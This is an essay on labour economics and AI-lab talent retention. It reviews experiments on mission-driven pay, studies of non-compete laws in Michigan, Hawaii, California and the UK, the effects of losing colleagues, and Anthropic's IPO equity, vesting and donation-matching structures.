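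The company then hired 170 of the applicants to describe street photographs from home over ten days. Those who had received the charity message spent about 17 seconds less on each photograph (the average was 140 seconds) and were slightly more accurate. They also worked about 20 minutes less a day. The higher wage attracted more accurate workers too. On alternate days the website told everyone that the day's work was for an educational charity. This cut the time a worker spent on each photograph by an estimated 24%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A mission therefore seems able to affect both who applies and how hard they work.

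Such messages may not always improve behaviour. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them neglected their main duty when the employer did good works. They suggest that people felt licensed to behave badly because they were already helping a good cause. Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in an experiment on lying to an employer. Social responsibility reduced misreporting about as much as asking workers to sign an honour code.

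### Higher pay and committed applicants

Neither Burbano nor Hedblom and colleagues directly measured how much their applicants cared about the cause. The theory of motivated agents predicts that generous pay will attract people who care less about the cause. Three experiments have tested this prediction with applicants for public-service jobs in poor regions, with conflicting results.

In Uganda, the development charity BRAC was recruiting village health promoters, a new job with uncertain earnings. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what candidates expected to earn without changing the job itself. *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that leaflets in some villages mentioned up to 200,000 shillings (about $59) a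 month and those in others up to 30,000 shillings (about $9). A third group of villages got a low-pay leaflet.

In Deserranno's recruitment experiment, which covered 4,863 potential applicants, the promise of higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. It also discouraged the most socially motivated candidates, who stayed longer and performed better. A separate experiment with 6,845 women helps to explain why: they thought a better-paid version of the job would do less good for the community, so they treated the pay as information about the job's purpose.

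*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) found that a higher advertised wage for public jobs in Mexico attracted abler applicants who were no less motivated. The government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. J-PAL reports that 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and the other 41 advertised 3,750. All 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and interest in public service. The higher wage also made people more likely to accept an offer. The labour supply elasticity was around 2, so a 10% higher wage brings in about 20% more workers. The higher wage partly made up for the drawbacks of the worst municipalities.

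When the Zambian government recruited for a new health post, its advertisements stressed benefits to the community in some districts and career prospects in others. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf et al., 2020) finds that career benefits attracted less committed applicants only at low levels of talent, and attributes this to what applicants could earn elsewhere.

Suppose the job pays $100 a week, and different people value serving the community at between $0 and $50 a week. A person applies if the pay plus the value she puts on the service at least matches what she could earn elsewhere. More talented people can earn more elsewhere. Someone who could earn $120 applies only if she values the service at $20 or more. The most talented applicant could earn $150 elsewhere and values the service at $50.

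If the job also offers a career path worth $40 a week, everyone who could earn $120 elsewhere will apply, including people who care nothing for the community, so applicants of that ability are less committed on average. The most talented applicant could now earn $190 elsewhere and still values the service at $50. An employer that hires from the top of this pool gets more able people who are just as committed.

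This could explain part of the disagreement, because the employers were not equally able to choose among applicants. In Mexico there were more than six applicants for each post. In Uganda higher pay made a post more likely to be filled, so BRAC was probably less selective. The experiments also varied pay by different amounts. The higher wage in Mexico was a third more than the lower one, while the highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was almost seven times the middle one. A rise of a third may not change what people think a job is for. Finally, the Mexican applicants answered questions about their motivation in an exam for the job, so they had good reason to seem public-spirited. Deserranno's conclusion rests partly on how long people stayed, which is harder to fake.

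In a newer project in Sierra Leone, *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied agricultural extension workers after the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016. They report that financial incentives and community monitoring both made a difference, with limited crowding out of other motives, but that changes to recruitment achieved little. So for improving services, a good applicant pool may matter less than what happens after people start work.

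### What carries over to researchers on millions

The finding most likely to apply to AI labs is that people accept less money for a job with features they value, and that the most able people may value those features most. Burbano's top-rated workers and Sauermann and Roach's most able scientists both fit this pattern. It suggests that labs should not expect the most sought-after researchers to care only about pay, which is consistent with Noam Brown's account of choosing OpenAI for its research.

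The size of the discount is much harder to apply to AI labs. A fifth of the salary and bonus of Maya, the hypothetical engineer, is $100,000. A fifth of everything she would earn next year, including vesting shares, is $388,000. Stern recorded only base salaries, so we can't tell from his estimate which sum is closer to what she would give up. Wealth could lead people to give up a larger share, as it might for Maya after her lab's listing. But people can also do things with millions of dollars that they can't do with a few hundred. A researcher who cares about reducing risks from AI might take the highest offer and give much of it away.

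The experiments also compared an employer that described a good purpose with one that didn't mention its purpose. Every frontier lab describes a good purpose, so only a difference between two labs' missions can justify lower pay at one of them. That difference may matter a lot to a safety researcher and not at all to an engineer who believes both labs' claims or neither's.

Burbano's explanation, that a company's generosity suggests it will treat workers well, should matter less at AI labs. The workers she studied knew almost nothing about the company, whereas an AI researcher can ask former colleagues who work at a lab. But researchers still depend on promises that are hard to verify, such as how many chips their team will get or when they can sell their shares. A lab's reputation for keeping its word could therefore be worth money for reasons unrelated to its mission.

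The Ugandan result depends on candidates learning about a job from its pay. AI researchers already know a lot about the labs, so a large offer probably changes their view of the work less. The Zambian result depends on candidates having good alternatives, so it could fail at the very top of the market. In the example, if nobody could earn more than $140 elsewhere, the job with a career path would appeal to all of the most talented people, whether or not they cared about the community. A lab may be in the same position if candidates expect its shares to rise so much that its offer is worth more to them than any rival's. Choosing the most talented candidates would then not favor committed ones, and the lab would have to test for commitment directly.

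These experiments also provide little evidence about retention. Hedblom and colleagues followed their workers for ten days. Deserranno found that socially motivated recruits stayed longer, but none of them would have lost shares by leaving. Equity could keep uncommitted staff from leaving until it vests, which would hide such a difference.

A lab could test the appeal of its mission by copying Hedblom and colleagues' design and having recruiters randomly choose whether to mention the mission in their first message. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as theirs, the lab would need to write to about 1,050 people. It could easily find that many software engineers. But the highest estimate of the number of elite AI researchers is about a thousand, so an experiment on that group would have to include nearly all of it.

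## Natural experiments on non-compete rules and the sudden loss of colleagues

Economists who cannot run an experiment can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some people but not others like them. Changes in the law have made it harder or easier for whole groups of workers to join a rival, and deaths and political dismissals have suddenly taken scientists away from their colleagues. None of these events happened at an AI lab, but the people affected did not choose them.

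### Michigan's accidental legalisation

In the United States, each state decides whether its courts enforce non-competes. Michigan had banned enforcement since 1905. In March 1985 it repealed a group of old antitrust laws, including the one containing the ban, and law journals pointed out the change within the year. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. A Michigan lawyer told them, "We backed our way into it." The accident is useful to researchers because legislators were not responding to a wave of resignations, which could itself have explained any change in how often people moved.

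Marx and colleagues compared Michigan with ten states that still refused to enforce non-competes. If 10 of every 100 Michigan inventors had changed employer before 1985 and 11 afterwards, while the figures elsewhere were 12 and 15, moves would have risen by 1 in Michigan and by 3 elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 2 fewer moves per 100 inventors, even though Michigan's total went up. The real figures followed a similar pattern, in which Michigan inventors moved no less than before but their mobility fell relative to that of inventors elsewhere.

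The 2008 draft followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change and counted a move whenever someone's next patent belonged to a different employer. This count misses anyone who moved and never patented again. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, put the relative fall in mobility at 8.1%. The estimate depends on the method, since the draft had put it at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry.

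The effect was stronger for inventors who worked in narrow technical fields. A general programmer can leave a software company for a bank without breaking a non-compete, but a specialist's best alternatives are usually competitors. For people who train frontier models, almost every employer that needs their experience is a rival lab.

Marx also interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, a field close to today's AI. A quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, and they reported lower pay and fading skills. No former employer had sued any of them. They complied because they expected trouble, so a non-compete can help retain staff even where a court might refuse to enforce it. A larger study, *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after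 the rule change and earned less when they did.

In a survey of engineers that Marx and Fleming describe, nearly 70% of those who had to sign a non-compete received it only after accepting the job and turning down their other offers, which made it harder to demand higher pay in return for signing. An AI researcher with several offers worth millions is better placed to ask about the clause before accepting.

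Non-competes can also drive inventors away from the places that enforce them. After 1985, inventors left Michigan for states that did not enforce the clauses, and the most productive were more likely to go. Marx and Fleming found the same pattern when they excluded moves to California. A lab that relies on non-competes might keep its current staff longer but deter the strongest recruits.

### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

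Hawaii deliberately changed its law in the opposite direction. From July 2015 it banned non-competes in new contracts at software and information technology businesses, along with clauses that stop people from recruiting their former colleagues. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared Hawaii's technology workers with people in other Hawaiian industries and with technology workers in other states. Combining the two comparisons removes the effects of changes that hit Hawaii's whole economy or the technology industry everywhere.

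The ban on non-competes raised the rate at which technology workers left their employers by about 11%. Before the ban, about 9.1% left in a typical quarter. Monthly pay rose by 4.2% for new hires but by only 0.7% for technology workers overall, probably because the ban did not cover contracts that people had already signed.

| Effect of the ban | First year | Next nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of new hires | up 5.5% | up 1.7% |
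| Pay of all technology workers | up 1.0% | up 0.1% |
| Share leaving each quarter | up 1.1 percentage points | up 0.7 percentage points |

The effects shrank quickly, and the later rise in overall pay is too small to distinguish from no change. The data end in early 2017, so they cannot show whether the ban had a lasting effect. The departures include people who lost their jobs as well as those who found better ones.

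Because Hawaii is a single small state, Balasubramanian and colleagues also studied 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average enforcement of non-competes had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state with no enforcement. If employers had paid workers enough to make up for signing non-competes, earnings should not have been lower.

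A 4% change in pay is small compared with the offers AI researchers receive, but most technology workers in Hawaii did not have rivals bidding for them. Johnson and Lavetti found that enforceable non-competes lower pay partly by stopping workers from taking advantage of a tight labour market. AI researchers have been in such a market since 2022, so a ban or a new restriction would probably change their pay by much more than 4%.

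### California and the failed federal ban

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, and its courts do not let employers avoid the rule by choosing another state's law in the contract. A researcher can therefore resign from OpenAI and start at Anthropic the following week, though she must still keep OpenAI's secrets. Californian labs instead rely mainly on unvested equity to retain staff. Until 2024, OpenAI also used exit agreements that put vested equity at risk for anyone who refused to promise not to criticise the company.

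The evidence for California is weaker than for Michigan, although many people credit this rule for Silicon Valley's success. Economists who compared American cities found unusually frequent job changes in California's computer industry, but they warned that they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible and that the local culture could also explain the pattern. California's rule is so old that nobody can compare the same workforce before and after it.

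Non-compete law could matter most after a stock market listing, when staff have enough money to start companies. Marx and Fleming describe biotechnology research which found that enforceable non-competes discouraged people from founding firms after listings and acquisitions. Anthropic has now listed, and no enforceable non-compete prevents its Californian staff from leaving to found a competitor.

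The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban almost all non-competes nationwide. It proposed the rule in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that the commission had no authority to make it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so state law still governs non-competes. The ban would have changed little for researchers in California and more for those in states such as New York, whose courts enforce clauses they consider reasonable.

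For society, the effect of non-competes on research depends on whether the extra investment they encourage outweighs the harm from ideas spreading less. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement led firms to spend more on research but produce fewer patents. They attribute this partly to the slower spread of knowledge when inventors change jobs less often. Frontier labs patent little of what they know, so patents would be a poor measure of this effect among them.

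### Google DeepMind and British reform

London-based Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-competes of up to a year, which English courts can enforce. In 2025 Nando de Freitas, a Microsoft executive who used to work at DeepMind, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Google has said it uses the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

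After her lab's listing, staying was worth $1.3 million a year to Maya, the hypothetical engineer, and a rival offered her $2.2 million. Suppose her lab were in London and her contract had a clause that let it keep her away from rivals for a year on her $400,000 salary. She would be $900,000 worse off that year and would need a full year at the rival to make up the loss. The clause therefore deters her about as much as another $900,000 of unvested equity would. Unlike equity, it does not run out as she stays, and it costs the lab nothing unless she resigns. The rival could still hire her by paying the $900,000 as a signing bonus, if it was willing to wait a year.

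It is unclear how well these clauses work at DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the firm Zeki on the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so many of them still joined direct rivals despite DeepMind's restrictions. But the data cover staff worldwide, including in California, and do not show whether people in London waited longer or decided not to leave.

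English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests, such as confidential information. As Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains, the law sets no maximum length, and employers generally do not have to pay departing staff during the ban. Courts ask whether a narrower restriction, such as a confidentiality clause, would be enough. A lab can argue that it would not, because a researcher's knowledge of company secrets is hard to separate from her general experience. But AI research moves quickly, and much of what she knows may be out of date well before a one-year ban ends.

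British governments have considered reforming non-compete rules for a decade. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) traces this back to a call for evidence in 2016. In 2023 the government planned to limit non-competes to three months, but it had not legislated when it lost the 2024 election. Some employers responded to the plan with longer notice periods and garden leave, which have much the same effect as non-competes.

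In September 2026 technology founders and investors asked the government to restrict all three practices. On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation so that non-competes would no longer prevent start-ups from hiring. The Budget later that month confirmed that the reforms would cover the whole economy. According to A&amp;O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government had not yet chosen between a ban, a maximum length and a salary threshold, or decided whether the law would affect existing contracts. The government plans another consultation and a detailed position in early 2027.

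These choices will determine whether the reform matters to DeepMind. A salary threshold that protected only lower earners would change nothing for its researchers. A duty to pay people during a non-compete might also change nothing, since DeepMind reportedly does so already. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) notes that Burnham criticised employers for leaving workers "held back and unpaid", which could point towards compulsory pay. Banning non-competes would have more effect, but DeepMind could lengthen notice periods unless the law limited those too.

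A UK ban on non-competes would give economists a natural experiment at a frontier lab, because they could compare departures from DeepMind's London and California offices before and after it. The test would be less clean than Michigan's, since staff who expected the ban might delay resigning until it came into force. If the law covered only new contracts, as in Hawaii, most current researchers would see no change at first.

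### What colleagues lose

The research on non-competes covers how rules affect departures, but not how much a lab loses when someone leaves. Comparing a team's work before and after a resignation would be misleading, because people often leave teams that are already in trouble. Three studies avoid this problem by examining losses of colleagues that were unrelated to how well the group was working.

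*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. It compared their co-authors with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was concentrated among co-authors who worked on similar questions, and having worked in the same place mattered much less.

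Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, studied the dismissal of Jewish and politically suspect scholars from German universities after the Nazis took power in 1933. Some departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics lost several members and others lost none. Waldinger compared the scientists who remained and found that losing colleagues in their department had no effect on their output, even when those colleagues were very distinguished or worked in the same specialism.

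Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American tax records to patents and followed the co-inventors of about 4,700 inventors who died prematurely. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. The main explanation was team-specific capital, the skill at working with particular people that builds up over years of collaboration. Disruption to the employer and the loss of a more senior person's guidance did not explain the effect.

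These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different relationships. Waldinger studied scientists in the same department, many of whom had never worked together. In an earlier version of that paper, which also examined co-authors, losing one of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Sharing a research question or a long collaboration therefore seems to matter more than sharing a department, which seems to matter little.

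Suppose Lena leads a team that trains models to reason, and she dies. Omar, in another office, works on the same problem and used to build on her ideas. Priya sat next to her but works on chip scheduling. Sam spent five years running experiments with her. The three studies suggest that Priya's work will hardly suffer, while Omar and Sam will both lose something. The lab can help Omar by hiring another expert on reasoning, but that person would not have worked with Sam for five years, so keeping the rest of the old team together would help Sam more.

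The lab as a whole can lose more than the remaining staff do, because Lena's own work there stops and she no longer attracts new people. In a later paper, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger studied whole departments and found that losing 10% of their scientists cut output by 0.2 standard deviations, a loss that persisted in the long run. Wartime bombing of university buildings reduced output less, and departments recovered from it. Losing star scientists was especially harmful because they drew other successful scientists to the department. A lab that loses a well-known leader may therefore find it harder to hire for years, even if her former team copes well.

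A leader's absence sometimes also makes room for others. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star life scientist died, people who had never worked with the star published more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. At a lab, a new leader might revive an approach that Lena had rejected, but only colleagues with access to the lab's chips and code could work on it, whereas academic outsiders could enter the field from other universities.

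### Resignations compared with deaths

Lab staff choose to leave, so their departures can result from problems as well as cause them. If a safety team's leader resigns because the lab has halved the team's computing power, the team's research would probably have slowed even if she had stayed. Blaming the whole slowdown on her resignation would exaggerate the effect of losing her. The estimates from deaths isolate the effect of losing a colleague.

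People also leave in groups. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 authors of the AlphaFold2 paper have now left. The studies of deaths mostly measure the loss of one person from a group that otherwise stays together, so they probably understate the damage to a lab that loses several at once. But DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects during the preceding year, according to the Financial Times, so the departures did not break up an intact team.

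When a group leaves together, it takes its team-specific capital with it. Sam could follow Lena to her new lab and keep almost all the value of their collaboration, while the old lab would lose both of them and the work they could do together. Rivals therefore have a reason to hire whole teams, and a lab has a reason to attend to a departing leader's closest collaborators in the weeks after she resigns. Hawaii's ban also covered clauses that would have limited this kind of recruiting.

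When a researcher resigns, a competitor often gains their skills, which does not happen when a researcher dies. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers between about 16,000 American companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI. The gains were two to three times as large as those from hiring other information technology workers, after allowing for the number of people involved. They came mainly from hiring staff of firms that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly, as many frontier labs do. Most of the companies were ordinary users of AI, so the size of the gain may not apply to labs. If Lena's skill is worth one month of progress a year to whichever lab employs her, her death would put her old lab a month further behind its rival, and her move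 to that rival could put it two months further behind.

Academics who change universities can keep writing papers with their old colleagues, but lab researchers who join a rival usually cannot, because both employers keep their methods secret. Lena's resignation would end her collaboration with Omar and Sam almost as completely as her death would, although she could still answer a general question or recommend them for a job. Unlike a death, a resignation with a notice period also gives the lab time to arrange a handover, if it trusts her enough to let her keep working.

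A non-compete changes only some of these losses. If Lena has to spend a year on garden leave, the rival lab waits a year for her skills, and some of the secrets she knows go out of date. But her old team still loses her on the day she stops work.

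## What company filings and reported offers show about pay and equity

A year of garden leave would cost Maya, the hypothetical engineer, about $900,000. Unvested shares in a lab that has grown quickly can be worth far more than that, but outsiders could only guess how much until Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the public.

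Auditors check the annual accounts in a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements. Figures for part of a year usually get a lighter review, but the company is still liable for them. Reports of individual job offers are much weaker evidence because they tend to come from anonymous sources or rival executives, who may want an offer to sound larger or smaller than it was. But a prospectus gives totals for the whole workforce, so it can't show what any particular researcher would lose by leaving.

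### Anthropic's options and stock units

On 30 June 2026, the shares covered by Anthropic's stock options were worth an estimated $98.2 billion more than staff would have to pay for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The average exercise price was $2.89 a share. Options accounting for $50.1 billion of this gain had already vested, so their holders could have bought the shares and resigned. Only the unvested options, which accounted for the other $48.1 billion, gave their holders a financial reason to stay.

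By 30 September the total had risen to $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The unvested part had therefore fallen from $48.1 billion to about $46 billion, even though the share price had risen. Investors had paid $58.90 a share in May. Anthropic's board valued the shares at about $71.43 at the end of September, as calculated from a footnote about charitable gifts in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. That rise of about a fifth would have lifted the $48.1 billion to about $58 billion. The missing $12 billion belonged to options that vested over the summer or that people forfeited by leaving, and the totals do not separate the two. At the listing price of $83, the remaining unvested options would be worth about $54 billion.

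Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units. Most vest over four years, and until the company listed, vesting also depended on the listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic had therefore recorded no cost for the units by 30 June. If it had listed that day, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for work that staff had already done. A further $23.7 billion of unrecognised expense was for work they had yet to do, over an average of about 2.1 years.

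So about nine-tenths of the cost of these units was still to come, which suggests that most of them went to recent recruits. The sum also understates what those recruits would lose by leaving, because accountants value a unit at the share price on the day the company grants it. After June the board approved another 91 million units, worth $5.8 billion at about $64 a share. The remaining cost of Anthropic's other equity awards was $3.1 billion, spread over an average of only 1.3 years. Longer-serving staff will therefore run out of unvested equity sooner than newer colleagues, unless the company gives them more.

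Anthropic told investors that failing to keep key staff was among its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is weak evidence that the company expects departures, since many companies give the same warning.

### A grant from 2024

Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports a New York Times estimate that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million of stock once it vests. The estimate fits the prospectus. Anthropic's options had an average exercise price of $1.30 that year, so $1 million covered about 769,000 shares. Those shares were worth $64 million at the $83 listing price. They would be worth $66 million at about $86 a share, and the stock opened well above the listing price. The employee would still have to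 pay $1 million to exercise all the options.

Suppose Nora received such a grant in November 2024 and it vests over four years. When Anthropic listed, half of it had vested and she would have forfeited the other half, about $33 million, by leaving. (Strictly she would have lost $32.5 million, because she would no longer have to pay the exercise price on those shares.)

A rival might have to offer more than $33 million to hire her. A $33 million grant that vested evenly over four years would bring her about $8 million a year, while staying would bring her $16.5 million a year for the next two years. To match that, the rival would have to double its grant or let it vest faster.

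The table shows how much Nora would forfeit later if the share price stayed the same and Anthropic gave her no new grants.

| Date | Share of grant vested | Value forfeited by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 50% | $33.0 million |
| May 2027 | 62.5% | $24.8 million |
| November 2027 | 75% | $16.5 million |
| May 2028 | 87.5% | $8.3 million |
| November 2028 | 100% | nothing |

A fall in the share price would have the same effect immediately. If the price halved, Nora would forfeit $16.5 million by leaving in November 2026, and a rival could hire her for half as much.

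If Nora turned down $10 million a year from a rival in November 2026, her refusal would show nothing about her commitment to Anthropic's mission, because she would earn more by staying. Refusing the same offer two years later would be strong evidence that she valued the work or the mission. Anthropic's departure figures will therefore be better evidence of employees' motives in 2027 and 2028, when the grants from its early years finish vesting.

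Most of Anthropic's staff have much less to lose than Nora, because they joined later. The next table assumes that each person received $1 million of stock at the price on the date shown, vesting over four years with a one-year cliff. Except in the first and last rows, the prices are what investors paid. Staff may have received their shares at a lower valuation, so their gains could be somewhat larger.

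| Date of grant | Share price then | Value at $83 a share | Forfeited by leaving in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.30 | $63.8 million | $31.9 million |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $14.8 million | $9.2 million |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $5.9 million | $4.4 million |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| September 2026 | $71.43 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

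The amount an employee would forfeit by leaving depends more on when she joined than on how hard she would be to replace. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage calendars and expenses, and said equity would be a major part of the pay. Andrew Benson, whose company, Hill, runs a market in private companies' shares, told Reuters that early staff in very junior roles should do better than people who took very senior roles just before the listing. A rival that wants Anthropic's researchers can hire recent arrivals most cheaply, including senior people Anthropic has just recruited from other labs.

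### The average and the largest fortunes

Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion at the listing price, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Few are likely to hold close to the average. For example, the average would still be $44 million if 500 people held $300 million each and the other 4,800 held about $17 million each.

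Rapid hiring explains why the distribution is so uneven. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four-fifths of its staff joined after the cheapest shares had gone. IBTimes UK reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. That implies about 2,000 employees a year earlier, so more than 3,000 of the 5,300 had less than a year's service. If the usual one-year cliff applied to them, they had no vested shares.

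Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, estimated that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees would hold at least $1 million of vested equity before tax. Estimates of how many hold at least $100 million range from about 400, which Fore takes from CNBC, to Hill's 598, which excludes the founders. Hill and Sacra based their estimates on public information and assumptions about when employees received shares, how many shares they sold and how many employees stayed. Because Hill and Sacra assumed a retention rate, their totals are not evidence that equity kept people at Anthropic.

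The prospectus gives a few individual holdings. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 a share, on which he would gain roughly $1 billion. The seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion.

### Selling shares before and after the listing

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares before the company listed. The May 2025 buyback used the price from Anthropic's March funding round, according to The Decoder. That was $5.61 a share, adjusted for a later share split. Someone who sold the maximum of $2 million gave up about 356,000 shares, which were worth nearly $30 million when Anthropic listed.

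A much larger tender offer followed in April 2026, when investors bought about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total. Current and former employees could take part, and the sellers included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, according to Protos. The total therefore overstates what ordinary staff received. Investors had lined up $5 billion to $6 billion, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic allows employees to sell shares at $350 billion valuation*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. The sale may have fallen short of that amount because staff kept shares they expected to rise in price, or because the company limited how many each person could sell.

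Tender offers can help a lab keep its staff. The 2025 buyback required two years' service, which gave employees with eighteen months a reason to stay. A successful sale also shows staff that they can turn their shares into money, which makes unvested shares a stronger reason to stay. However, the cash also makes it easier for employees who sell to resign.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. If those percentages apply to Nora's vested stock, she could raise $3.3 million at once and another $11.6 million early in 2027. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the full timetable from the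 preliminary prospectus, which also covers other shareholders. Up to 1.6 billion shares could become available in the first 76 days, with further releases after each set of results well into 2027.

This timetable may delay some departures, though like any lock-up it does not require anyone to stay. A researcher who wants to fund a start-up herself will have much more money to do so after the 2026 results.

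After the two early opportunities to sell, most employees will have to schedule their sales in advance. According to Mint, they must state the number of shares, the price and the date in a written plan, which they can set up only during a five-day period around each quarter's results. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum. Companies usually require such plans only of senior managers, but requiring them of everyone lets executives discuss sensitive financial information with the whole staff. If the rule stops applying when someone resigns, as trading rules for employees often do, it gives people with a lot of vested stock a small reason to leave.

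### Matched donations and votes for employees

Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of vested shares to charity. Staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later get a one-for-one match, limited to a quarter of their grant. Those who joined earlier get a three-for-one match, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch.

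Anthropic's donation match makes leaving more costly for anyone who values the donations. Suppose Nora has promised a quarter of her $66 million grant, or $16.5 million, and plans to take it from the half that has not vested. If she leaves, she loses the other $16.5 million of that half, which she would have kept, and charities lose $33 million from her gift and the match. A rival would have to offer $49.5 million to make up for all of it, compared with $33 million for someone with no interest in giving. If she had joined a few months earlier and qualified for the three-for-one match, the charities would lose $66 million and the total would be $82.5 million.

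So the match does most to retain the people who care most about doing good with their money. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to organisations linked to AI safety research and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. A safety researcher may therefore stay both to get the shares and to give them to safety groups outside the company. However, the match gives her no further reason to stay once her shares have vested and she has donated them.

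About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching program, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to one, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged money came from longer-serving staff on the three-for-one terms. The $23 billion is only about a tenth of what employees are thought to own. Pledges are weaker evidence of commitment than completed gifts, because some people may not follow through and American donors can save tax by giving shares away. But employees have already donated some shares, and Anthropic recorded a cost of $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to match those given in August.

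Anthropic employees other than the founders can hold Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters but no right to profits, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes. Employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to Zvi, who read the prospectus closely. The founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board.

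In Hirschman's terms, Class E shares give employees a formal voice, which grows with how much they pledge to donate. A researcher who cares about how Anthropic is run might stay partly to keep her vote, if she would lose it by resigning. The vote probably matters much less than her unvested stock. The largest donors will mostly be people who joined early, so a safety researcher who arrived in 2026 will have little say even if she pledges the maximum share of her grant.

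Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, although the pledges are revocable and not legally binding, according to IBTimes UK. They would keep control of the company even if they gave away 98%, because a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, and the Class E shares expire with it. Keeping control therefore gives the founders as a group a reason to stay that is unrelated to vesting.

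### OpenAI's stock pay and vesting

OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its pay comes from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, based on figures the company gave investors. Anthropic's stock pay cost $1.2 billion in 2025, or roughly $600,000 for each of the about 2,000 people it employed that September.

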